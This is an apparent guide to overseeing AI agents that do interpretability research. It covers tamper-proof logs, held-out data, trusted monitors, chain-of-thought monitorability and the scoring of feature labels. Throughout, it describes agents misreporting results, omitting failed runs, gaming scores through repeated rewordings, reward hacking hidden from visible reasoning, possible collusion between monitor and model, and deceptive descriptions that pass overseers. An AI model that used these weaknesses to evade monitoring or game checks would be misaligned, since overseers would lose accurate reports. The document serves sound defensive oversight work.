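| Plan, saved before the first experiment | Whether the agent changed its hypothesis or method after seeing results |
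| Code and software versions | Whether the program runs and computes what the report describes |
| Data and the rule for choosing it | Whether the agent left out inconvenient examples |
| Execution log | Whether each experiment took place, and what it returned |
| Failed and abandoned runs | How many attempts lie behind a positive result, and which leads the agent dropped |
| Report | Which claims the agent stands behind, and which result supports each one |

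The plan is useful because a quiet change of method would be very hard to notice without it. Suppose an agent plans to ablate a component by replacing its output with an average, finds almost no effect, and switches to setting the output to zero, which has a large effect. The final report could describe the second experiment accurately and still mislead readers by omitting the first. In Bai and colleagues' sample of 30 projects by agents and people, about 23% failed the check that every planned step appeared in the implementation.

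The agent shouldn't have to stick to a bad plan, though. Goodfire wants its agents to follow surprising leads and abandon unproductive ones, which a fixed checklist doesn't allow. The agent can revise its plan freely if the system keeps each version with its date and the agent's reason for the change.

An agent's code can reveal choices that its report leaves out. In one of Bai and colleagues' cases, an agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. Code can also clear an agent of suspicion. Human reviewers criticised another agent for switching to a different target model without justification, but its code showed that it would switch only if the original model failed to load.

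Failed runs matter because they show how many tests the agent ran. Suppose an agent tests 20 components that do nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the positive result will think the chance was 5%.

The system should save the code and output of each notebook cell to a transcript as the cell runs. The notebook alone isn't an adequate log, because an agent can run cells out of order, edit them afterwards or delete them. The transcript should also include the agent's messages and visible reasoning, so that a monitor can read them alongside what the code did.

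### Who keeps the log and the held-out data

A program outside the sandbox should write the log, and the agent should not be able to change or delete entries. If the agent needs its earlier results, it can have a copy. This protects the log from sabotage and from an agent that deletes records of failures while tidying its files.

The people who keep the log should have no stake in the finding being right. A research team hoping to publish has a reason to overlook a failed run, so a security or review team is a better choice. If the finding affects whether a company releases a model, someone outside the company should also be able to read the log. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation of the company's cybersecurity incidents. METR could see transcripts from outside the period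 of the incidents and speak to employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

While assembling transcripts for METR for that investigation, Anthropic found some that its own earlier scan had missed. As a simple precaution, the system can number every run when it starts. A checker can then compare the list of runs with the stored transcripts and ask about any gaps.

A checker uses held-out data, which are examples the agent never sees, to test whether the agent's explanation predicts the target model's behaviour on new inputs. If the agent can read these examples, it can write an explanation that fits them and little else. The checker should keep them on a separate system and score the explanation only after the agent submits a final version. If the checker returned a score after every draft, the agent could keep whichever changes raised the score and gradually learn the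 answers.

Published datasets make poor held-out data because the agent's underlying model may have been trained on them. New examples take more work to produce, and the agent can't learn from any that are set aside for the checker. When the dataset is small, withholding examples can noticeably weaken the investigation, so it may be better for the checker to write new test cases than to withhold a large share of the existing ones.

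## Monitoring transcripts with a trusted model

An agent that labels features around the clock writes far more than people can read. Overseers therefore start with a monitor, a model or program that scores each transcript for how suspicious or faulty it looks, and people then read the transcripts with the highest scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring can detect, but warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

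If the agent runs on an untrusted model, at least one monitor should run on a trusted one. The overseer has to choose that model, decide what it reads, write the question it answers, set the score at which it raises a flag, and assign people to handle the flags.

### Choosing the monitor

Teams usually trust a model because they think it is too weak to keep up a deception. They should write this argument down for the exact version they use, along with the tests that version failed, because the argument may not hold for the next version. An older model from the same developer may qualify as trusted, and so may a small open model that the team runs itself.

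Leading companies often use more capable monitors instead. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one frontier agent monitor another, and monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may understand transcripts very well, but its developer can't argue that it is too weak to deceive. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators inside the company to test whether the monitors are trustworthy, cover every internal use, and would detect a rogue agent. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

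A monitor built on the agent's own underlying model is also likely to share its misconceptions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists a weak monitor and collusion between monitor and model as two ways the same part of a monitoring system can fail. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, since a weak monitor misses faults it can't understand and a strong one might understand a fault but not report it.

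The overseer can get some of the benefits of both a trusted model and a stronger untrusted one by having both read every transcript. The untrusted model can add flags but not remove any, so the worst it can do if it is dishonest is omit flags or waste the reviewers' time. When Goodfire paired models from different developers, GPT-5 read the transcripts of a Claude Code session and found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

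### Actions only, or visible reasoning too

A monitor can read the agent's actions alone (its code, tool calls, results and report) or read its chain of thought as well, which is the visible reasoning a model writes while working out what to do. The actions may show that an agent dropped half of its data, and the chain of thought may show why.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* used three types of test to measure how much the reasoning helps a monitor. In the first, researchers add something to the task that may influence the model, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the monitor can detect the influence. In the second, the monitor looks for the steps that a task requires. In the third, it predicts some property of the model's output. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the tests, describes one in which the model lacks information it needs. The monitor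 has to predict whether the model will admit this or will instead give a misleading answer or claim to have finished. An agent that reports an ablation it never ran is a similar case.

In one study, frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the models' reasoning outperformed monitors that read only their actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. An overseer therefore has some reason not to save money by cutting an agent's reasoning short.

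Reading an agent's reasoning can also make a monitor too lenient. An agent that has convinced itself of a false conclusion will have written a persuasive case for it, which a weaker model may accept. A team can guard against this by running the monitor twice, once on the actions and results alone and once on the whole transcript, and flagging the run if either score is high. This catches more bad runs but also wrongly flags more good ones. If each pass wrongly flags 5% of good runs, the two together will wrongly flag between 5% and 10%.

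When a transcript is too long for the monitor to read at once and has to be split, each piece should come with the agent's plan and final report. Otherwise the monitor can't detect that the agent changed its method halfway through and left the change out of the report.

### Writing the scoring question

The essay *Misalignment classifiers* distinguishes two kinds of monitor that are easy to confuse. A control monitor is meant to reduce the risk an agent poses, so its value depends on whether it identifies dangerous actions. A misalignment classifier looks for attempts to do something the agent knows its rules forbid.

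Neither question would catch an honest mistake. An agent that misreads a graph has done nothing dangerous and broken no rule, but its finding is still false. The monitor could instead answer a question such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that a claim in this report lacks support from an experiment in this log?" This covers both invented data and honest mistakes without requiring the monitor to guess at motives. A separate question can cover attempts to reach off-limits files or websites, because those may need a quicker response from different people.

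The monitor should quote the passage behind each high score, so that the human reviewer knows where to start and a short program can check that the passage appears in the transcript. Some checks don't need a language model. A script can compare the files the agent opened with the files it had permission to open, or the number of runs in the log with the number in the report.

The first version of a question will rarely be good enough. In a study of models that cheat on tests, UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute still treated its results as lower bounds, which seems wise because examples found by hand are probably easier to spot than the rest. A team that follows this procedure should also use separate examples for revising the question and for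 the final measurement. Otherwise it will tailor the question to the examples it measures on and overestimate how well the monitor works.

### Detection, false alarms and precision

The detection rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are actually bad, which is what a reviewer experiences. If b is the share of all runs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

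precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

In an invented example, an agent completes 1,000 runs, 10 of which are bad. A monitor with a 70% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 7 of the bad runs. It also flags about 50 of the 990 good runs, so its precision is about 12%, and a reviewer will find nothing wrong in about seven of every eight flagged runs.

At 2.2 hours per review (the source for this figure is in the discussion of re-running experiments), the flagged runs would take one person about 124 hours, or roughly three working weeks. That is nearly 18 hours for each bad run found, but still much better than having no monitor. Reviewing every run would take 2,200 hours, and 57 runs picked at random would contain about half a bad run on average.

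Precision is low here mainly because bad runs are rare. The same monitor would have a precision of 93% on a test set where half the transcripts are bad, 61% if 10% of runs were bad, and 1.4% if only 0.1% were bad. A precision figure from a test is therefore nearly useless to an overseer who doesn't know what fraction of the test transcripts were bad.

The overseer can't choose the detection and false-alarm rates separately. The monitor scores each run, and the overseer sets the score above which a run is flagged. Lowering this threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. The table continues the invented example with a higher and a lower threshold.

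| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 5 | about 10 | 34% | 33 hours |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 7 | about 50 | 12% | 124 hours |
| Low | 90% | 20% | 9 | 198 | 4% | 455 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches two more bad runs and adds about 92 hours of review. Lowering it from middle to low catches another two but adds about 331 hours.

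*Monitoring Monitorability* summarises a monitor's performance in one score, the detection rate multiplied by the share of good runs that the monitor doesn't flag. In the example, this score is about 0.50 for the high threshold, 0.67 for the middle and 0.72 for the low. The low threshold looks best because the score doesn't account for how rare bad runs are or how long a review takes. The score is a reasonable way to compare models in a laboratory test, but an overseer shouldn't use it to set a threshold.

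It is better to choose the threshold by how much harm a missed error would do. For routine feature labels, the high threshold may be plenty. In a search for hidden goals that could decide whether a company releases a model, 455 hours might be well worth spending. A team can also use several thresholds, with a lower one for the runs behind its most important findings.

### Sending flagged runs to people

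Large developers put several automatic stages between the first flag and a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on the model's internal activity, which require access to the backbone's internals. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, in that order, before a person responds. This lets developers run checks that need little compute on all the traffic and save the more demanding ones for the few cases that look worst.

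Each stage can also discard a real problem. If the monitor in the example flags 70% of bad runs and a second stage, which filters the flags, keeps 80% of those, only 56% of bad runs will reach a person. If the person recognises 90% of these, the whole system finds about half of the bad runs. The detection rate to measure and report is the whole system's, which can be much lower than the monitor's.

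Even a small team needs a rule for what happens to a finding while its run is under review. The safest rule is to hold the finding back, because colleagues may otherwise build on it before anyone reads the flag. The reviewer should start with the passage the monitor quoted, then check the code and output around it, and record a verdict with reasons. The team can use these verdicts to measure the monitor's precision in real use, but not to learn about the runs it missed.

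Spot checks are a slow way to find bad runs that the monitor did not flag. In the example, about 943 runs go unflagged and 3 of them are bad. Reading 100 unflagged runs at random would take reviewers 220 hours and give them only about a 29% chance of seeing a bad run.

### Review during a run and afterwards

Goodfire has used critic agents in three ways. A post-hoc critic reviews a finished experiment for errors, flaws in the method and other limitations. A live critic watches the agent work and steps in when it sees an attempted shortcut. A researcher can also chat with a side critic about another model's ongoing session. The GPT-5 critic that found the error in Claude Sonnet 4's code was one of these. Goodfire's examples show that critics can find real errors, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

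Live review can prevent irreversible harm. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among three changes the institute promised to make before resuming its highest-risk tests, after agents in one test had acted against real people. Live review can also prevent wasted work. If an agent replaces a missing dataset with invented numbers in its first hour, stopping it then avoids having to throw away the next ten hours of work.

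A live monitor has to judge each step without knowing what comes next. If the agent makes up a dataset, it might be starting a fraud or just testing its plotting code. False alarms also add up over a long run. For example, if the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent, a run of 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one needless interruption. When a critic argues with the agent, the agent may respond by rewording its report instead of fixing its experiment.

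After the run, a reviewer can compare the plan, the log and the report as a whole without hurrying. A false finding usually does no harm until someone relies on it, so a later review is soon enough for most interpretability work, provided the team holds findings back until then. A sensible division is to monitor live for forbidden actions and obvious shortcuts, and to assess the quality of the science afterwards.

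### What a transcript shows and what it hides

Forbidden actions are the easiest to find because the team knows in advance which files and websites are off limits, and any attempt to open one appears in the log. Invented data is also fairly visible, since the code has to generate numbers where it should load them. A monitor can search the code for each ablation in the report to find any that are missing, and it can find discarded runs by comparing the number of runs with the number reported. Exaggeration is a little harder to find, but a monitor can still compare the adjective in the report with the number it describes.

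A poor choice of experiment is much harder to detect. Suppose an agent believes that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It tests the feature on fifty pictures of the bridge and fifty of kittens, and the feature separates them perfectly. The code is correct, the data are real and the report is accurate. But the feature might equally well represent all suspension bridges, and the agent never tested any others. The transcript would look the same whether the agent didn't think of other bridges or left them out on purpose, and choosing kittens for the comparison looks like a routine research decision.

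Changing the scoring question can help somewhat. The overseer can ask the monitor which other explanations would predict the same results, then have the agent test the best of them. This improves the finding whatever the agent's motives were. But the monitor needs scientific imagination, the ability a weak trusted model is most likely to lack.

### Whether visible reasoning can be relied on

Visible reasoning helps a monitor only while it reflects what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended monitoring it but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In March 2026 OpenAI still found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but the evidence since then is less encouraging.

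Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on reward hacking also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

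This was one small run with one comparison, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction is still worrying, because someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought hacking was decreasing when it was actually increasing.

Nearly two thirds of the hacks still left a trace in the reasoning at the end of training, so reading it remained a good way to catch them. But clean reasoning became weaker evidence that a run contained no hack. For example, if 1% of runs contained a hack and honest runs never mentioned one, the chance that a run with clean reasoning contained a hack would rise from about 0.11% with Google's starting figure to about 0.37% with the final one.

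A developer can avoid this mistake by hiding the reasoning from its graders, but it can still lose monitorability in other ways. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as one cause. It also cites a more basic concern, that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training aimed at the answer may change the reasoning too.

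OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines two proxies for monitorability: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models got better at unwritten reasoning as their base models got better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

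They call both measures imperfect, and other work supports this. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control over reasoning with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the control task and the monitorability test. A model's ability to control its reasoning therefore does not, on its own, reliably predict how much a monitor will miss.

However, direct measurements agree with OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The post predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring very probably won't be adequate for what developers now use it for. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) likewise reports that many of the properties that make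 AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had anticipated.

The overseer of an interpretability agent therefore learns much more from an admission in the agent's reasoning than from the absence of one. A reviewer can reject a finding at once if the agent admits to inventing data, but a finding whose reasoning looks clean still needs support from the code, the results and later experiments.

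Overseers should also measure how much their monitor depends on the reasoning by scoring the same test transcripts with and without it. A monitor that catches 70% of bad runs with the reasoning and 65% without it will hold up fairly well if monitorability declines, but one that drops to 30% will not. The team needs to repeat the comparison for each new backbone, because a model's successor may behave differently and nobody may have checked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody noticed because the benchmark for measuring this did not exist when the model came out.

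## Checking descriptions of single features

An agent's description of a feature may be wrong even if its transcript shows nothing suspicious. Anyone with access to the target model can test the description against the feature's activity. For example, a feature described as responding to weddings should be active on passages about weddings and inactive on passages about plumbing. A checker can give the description to a second model, ask it to predict where the feature will be active, and compare its predictions with the feature's recorded activity.

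The second model can be weaker than the one that wrote the description, so an overseer can use a trusted model. To score a description, a model only has to compare it with a passage, whereas writing one means studying dozens of passages and working out what they share. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A model that would never have found this pattern can still recognise that "won't stop" fits it.

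### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, the oldest of the three common scores, is the one OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons. It is the correlation between the activity s that the scoring model predicts for each token (a word or part of a word) and the true activity a:

simulation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

where i runs over the tokens, and s̄ and ā are the averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. Simulation uses a lot of computing power because the model has to make a prediction for every token. It also favours broad descriptions. As EleutherAI points out, a model that expects activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

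In 2024 EleutherAI tried two cheaper scores. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and picks the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the feature's activity range, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. A model that picked everything would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups:

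detection = ½ × (activating passages accepted / all activating passages + other passages rejected / all other passages)

In fuzzing, each passage has some words marked, and the model judges whether those are the words on which the feature is active. Some markings are right and others are deliberately wrong:

fuzzing = ½ × (right markings accepted / all right markings + wrong markings rejected / all wrong markings)

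Guessing gives about 0.5 on both. Some researchers instead use the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random positive example above a random negative one.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" could do very well on fuzzing, because "stop" is always the active word in the passages that activate the feature. Detection can expose what the label leaves out, but only if the test includes passages where "stop" appears without either word.

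Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that using the open model Llama 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also had people rate 81 descriptions. The scores' rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so all three scores are informative but often disagree with people about individual descriptions.

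Smaller scoring models gave the same descriptions lower scores, but EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes were correlated. A weak model may therefore rank descriptions usefully even though its scores are lower. An overseer who changes the scoring model should set a new pass mark. To see how low the new model scores wrong descriptions, the overseer can pair some features with other features' descriptions and score those pairs.

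### Who picks the test passages

In an invented example, an agent gives EleutherAI's feature the label "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. The scoring model uses the label to recognise 48 of 50 activating passages. The checker adds 50 random passages that don't activate the feature, and the model wrongly accepts one. The checker then replaces the random passages with 50 closely related ones about stopping, refusing and forbidding things. The model wrongly accepts 15 of these because they contain "stop" in some other phrase.

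random passages: ½ × (48/50 + 49/50) = 0.97

related passages: ½ × (48/50 + 35/50) = 0.83

If all 50 of the related passages had contained "stop" and the model had accepted every one, the score would have been 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The same label on the same feature can look excellent or worthless depending on the test passages, so whoever picks them largely determines the score. The agent that wrote the description must not pick them, even if it is honest, because an agent that hasn't thought of an alternative explanation won't think of passages that test it.

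A score of 0.97 can also go with very low precision, because most features are rarely active, just as bad runs are rare. Paulo and colleagues put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the total for a typical feature. If the "stop" feature were active in 1 passage out of 10,000, an error rate of 1 in 50 would produce about 200 false matches for each real one. (The checker can't avoid this by testing only on ordinary text, because 100 random passages would have a 99% chance of containing no activating passage at all.)

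One way to find closely related passages is to look at what activates similar features. This matters because different features often get the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two models, and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. It may be true of all of them, and each could get a high detection score, but a reader can't use it to tell any one of them from the other 100.

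McCann proposes a discrimination score. For each feature, the checker finds its neighbours, the features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. The checker then gives the scoring model one text that activates only the feature and another that activates only a neighbour, and the model uses the description to tell them apart. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes about 32 times as much work as ordinary detection, so it makes most sense for descriptions that somebody plans to rely on.

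McCann has not yet tried the score on machine-written labels. Many of the 722 features come from the same area of grammar, so repeated labels are probably less common in a whole dictionary. But a dictionary with 131,072 features and labels of about three words will surely contain many repeats.

### Tests by the agent and tests the agent can't see

Some agents write their own test prompts. InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used to revise one-pass labels, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if its description is right and 12 similar prompts that should not. It then ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures and averages the ranks.

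| Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| Detection | A judge model's yes-or-no answers on five activating and five other passages, scored by F1 |
| Fuzzing | How often the judge accepts randomly marked words as the active ones |
| Surprisal | The judge's ratings of how well each passage fits the description |
| Embedding similarity | How close the description is in meaning to each group of passages, according to a small text-comparison model |
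| p-value | Whether the feature is more active on one group of passages than the other |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference in standard deviations |
| Coherence | The judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the description fits the top passages |

Seven measures sound more independent than they are. Four depend on a judge model's opinion, and the p-value and Cohen's d measure the same gap in activity. The fuzzing measure includes no wrong answers for the judge to reject, so a judge that accepted everything would produce a perfect score. Most importantly, the agent's own prompts influence nearly all of the results.

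Self-testing can still improve a description. In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's cases, the original label said a feature responded to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent's tests showed that it mainly responded to informal French. An overseer can let the agent use its seven measures to draft a description, then score the final version on held-out passages.

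Tan and colleagues did this in SAEScientist-Bench, where agents start from a concept and look for the feature that best matches it. Each agent could write as many test texts as it liked, but the researchers scored its choice on a fixed, hidden set. The set contained texts that express the concept, unrelated texts, and "hard negatives", which are easy to confuse with the concept. For example, a hard negative for the concept of Portuguese text might be an English text about Portuguese.

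The hidden texts exposed mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna chose features for Portuguese that were inactive on some ordinary Portuguese sentences, such as a passage about rain, but active on irrelevant English text, such as a warranty statement. Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible English control and measured more activity on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but chose the feature anyway.

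Opus 5 did much better on the concept of cats. It found a promising feature that was active on sentences about cats, tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and saw that it was just detecting the letters "cat". An agent can therefore be good at designing tests and still unreliable at reading the results, even on similar tasks. The overseer can easily check for this by recomputing the comparison from the agent's own log.

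Tan and colleagues scored each feature on how well it separated texts with the concept from other texts, using 100 × (2 × AUC − 1) with a minimum of 0. The best agent's features averaged 92.9 across the 20 concepts, and those chosen by human experts averaged 98.9. The result is encouraging, but the hidden sets were small. The Portuguese set had eight Portuguese texts and twelve others, so one odd text could noticeably change the score.

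### What the scores reward

Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed descriptions of 50 features from Gemma 2, an open Google model. The descriptions came from Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used pipeline for one-pass labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted each description to be accurate, clear about its limits, short, and explicit about any effect on the model's output. They judged that 19 of the 50 (38%) failed:

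- Seven did not match the range of texts that activate the feature.
- Seven described the input when the feature was really about what the model would write next.
- Three were unclear or far too long. One took 89 words to describe a pattern that the reviewers described in 14.
- Two were factually wrong. One described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it was active on tokens ending in "u".

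So 38% of the descriptions were inadequate, but far fewer were simply false. The figure comes from one team's judgement of one layer in a small model. Even if those 50 features were typical, the sample is small enough that the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these problems. It could test hypotheses, look for counterexamples and change the feature's activity while the model was writing. They compared its descriptions of 27 features with Delphi's and with descriptions by human experts who had similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine descriptions and scored all of them.

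| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The experts' descriptions scored barely better than guessing on detection and fuzzing, although the experts had written them to meet the quality criteria. One expert wrote that a feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59% on detection. Delphi's description of the same feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

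Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were more accurate but harder for the scoring model to apply. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top ones, and these weaker activations are much messier. A description that covers them needs qualifications, which the scoring model handled badly. Some of the experts' descriptions may also just have been worse, since the people who judged them to be better had also chosen the criteria.

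They also tentatively suggest that all three methods are performing nearly as well as the features allow, because many features have no neat one-sentence meaning. That may be true, but the experts' low scores are poor evidence for it. The scoring method is at least part of the problem if a careful description can score nearly 40 points lower than a simple one.

The agent adapted to the scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that as they revised its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's because those scored well. On one feature, it stopped investigating and tried 45 rewordings of its description to gain two percentage points. It also rarely used the tool for finding a feature's effects on output, since finding them did not raise its score. This behavior is a good reason to withhold the held-out score from an agent until it submits a final description.

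### How much a score changes by chance

A difference of two percentage points is probably not worth pursuing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when researchers alter parts of the procedure that shouldn't matter much. They changed the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions, using two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

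For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

An ICC of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

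| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, but even its results depended heavily on the draw. Simulation scores from one draw did essentially nothing to predict which features would score well in the next, and the slightly negative figures are best read as zero. Fuzzing was poor throughout, and even rewording a description without changing its meaning changed which features scored well. This seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. The two teams used different models and procedures, so an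 overseer should test fuzzing on its own setup before relying on it.

Some instability is reasonable, since a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found that scores agreed poorly between two collections of general web text, where differences in subject matter don't explain the disagreement. They used only one scoring model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact figures may not carry over to other setups.

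Averages across many features were much steadier than scores for single features. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two batches of labels than for deciding whether one label is good, which is what people usually want to know.

Repeating the test helps. If one draw has an ICC of r, the average of m independent draws has an ICC of

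mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Based on the table's figures for detection, a checker would need to average about 5 draws on Pythia or 14 on Apertus to reach 0.5. Testing on more passages also helps. With 100 passages, chance alone could move the score of 0.83 in the invented "stop" example by about 0.07 in either direction.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers report the collection of texts, how they chose the examples, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. An overseer can require the same information with every score, along with the name of the scoring model.

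### Why a high score isn't proof

A score depends on the description, the scoring model and the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) offers a way to examine the feature alone. A person or model sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the fifth. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People averaged 65% on 56 features, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

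This test doesn't use a description, so the agent can't influence the result by choosing its words. If people and models can find the odd passage but the description scores badly, the problem is probably the description or the scoring model. If neither can find it, the feature may have no clear meaning. The test also shows that a scoring model can be too weak, since Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model Paulo and Belrose tried, found the odd passage only 27% of the time.

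Simulation, detection and fuzzing also measure only correlation. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. A description can correctly predict when a feature is active without capturing what the feature does. Tan and colleagues tested what features do by steering, which means turning a feature up while the model writes, as Anthropic did with its Golden Gate Bridge feature. The features that Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna chose for Portuguese did not make the model write any Portuguese in six test prompts. Across all concepts, the best agent's features scored 31.5 out of 100 on steering, and the experts' features scored 57.8.

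A label can also score poorly even though its feature has a recognizable effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. An overseer who discarded every low-scoring label would lose features like this one, so it is worth steering with a low-scoring feature before discarding it. Causal tests matter even more for circuits, because findings about circuits are about what the components do.

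An average score can also hide problems with the most important features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found some in which the features that accounted for the most activity were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An ordinary average gives these features the same weight as features that are almost never active. Weighting features by their share of the activity would better measure how much of the model the labels explain.

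All of these problems can arise with an honest agent. In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) showed that language models can also write misleading descriptions that score about as well as reference labels and pass an overseeing model. So if the agent's underlying model is untrusted, a high score can't establish that the agent was honest, even with a second score of the same kind.

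Scores are still a good way to sort labels. A checker can send low-scoring labels back for more work, let high-scoring ones through for browsing or suggesting experiments, and audit a random sample to estimate how many are wrong. If an important claim depends on one label, the held-out passages should include some that activate the feature weakly and some that activate similar features. Someone should also steer with the feature and read a sample of the passages that activate it. These checks are practical for a few dozen labels, but not for 131,072.

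## Checking explanations of circuits

An explanation of a circuit is a set of claims about what its components do, such as "this attention head copies a name to the end of the sentence". Ordinary code can run a causal test of such a claim, so the result doesn't depend on the honesty of the agent or of any other model. But someone has to work out what the claim predicts, which is often harder than running the test.

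### From a claim to an experiment

Wang and colleagues studied the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that three attention heads, which they called name movers, normally do most of the last step. Each attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output. One is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero).

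Haklay and colleagues had their agent study the same head. The agent reported that the head attends to the person who isn't acting, here Mary, and makes that person's name the likely next word. This matches the published account. But it also reported that the head passes on positional information and not the name's identity, because patching had not transferred specific names. It is hard to see how a head could promote "Mary" without passing on which name it is.

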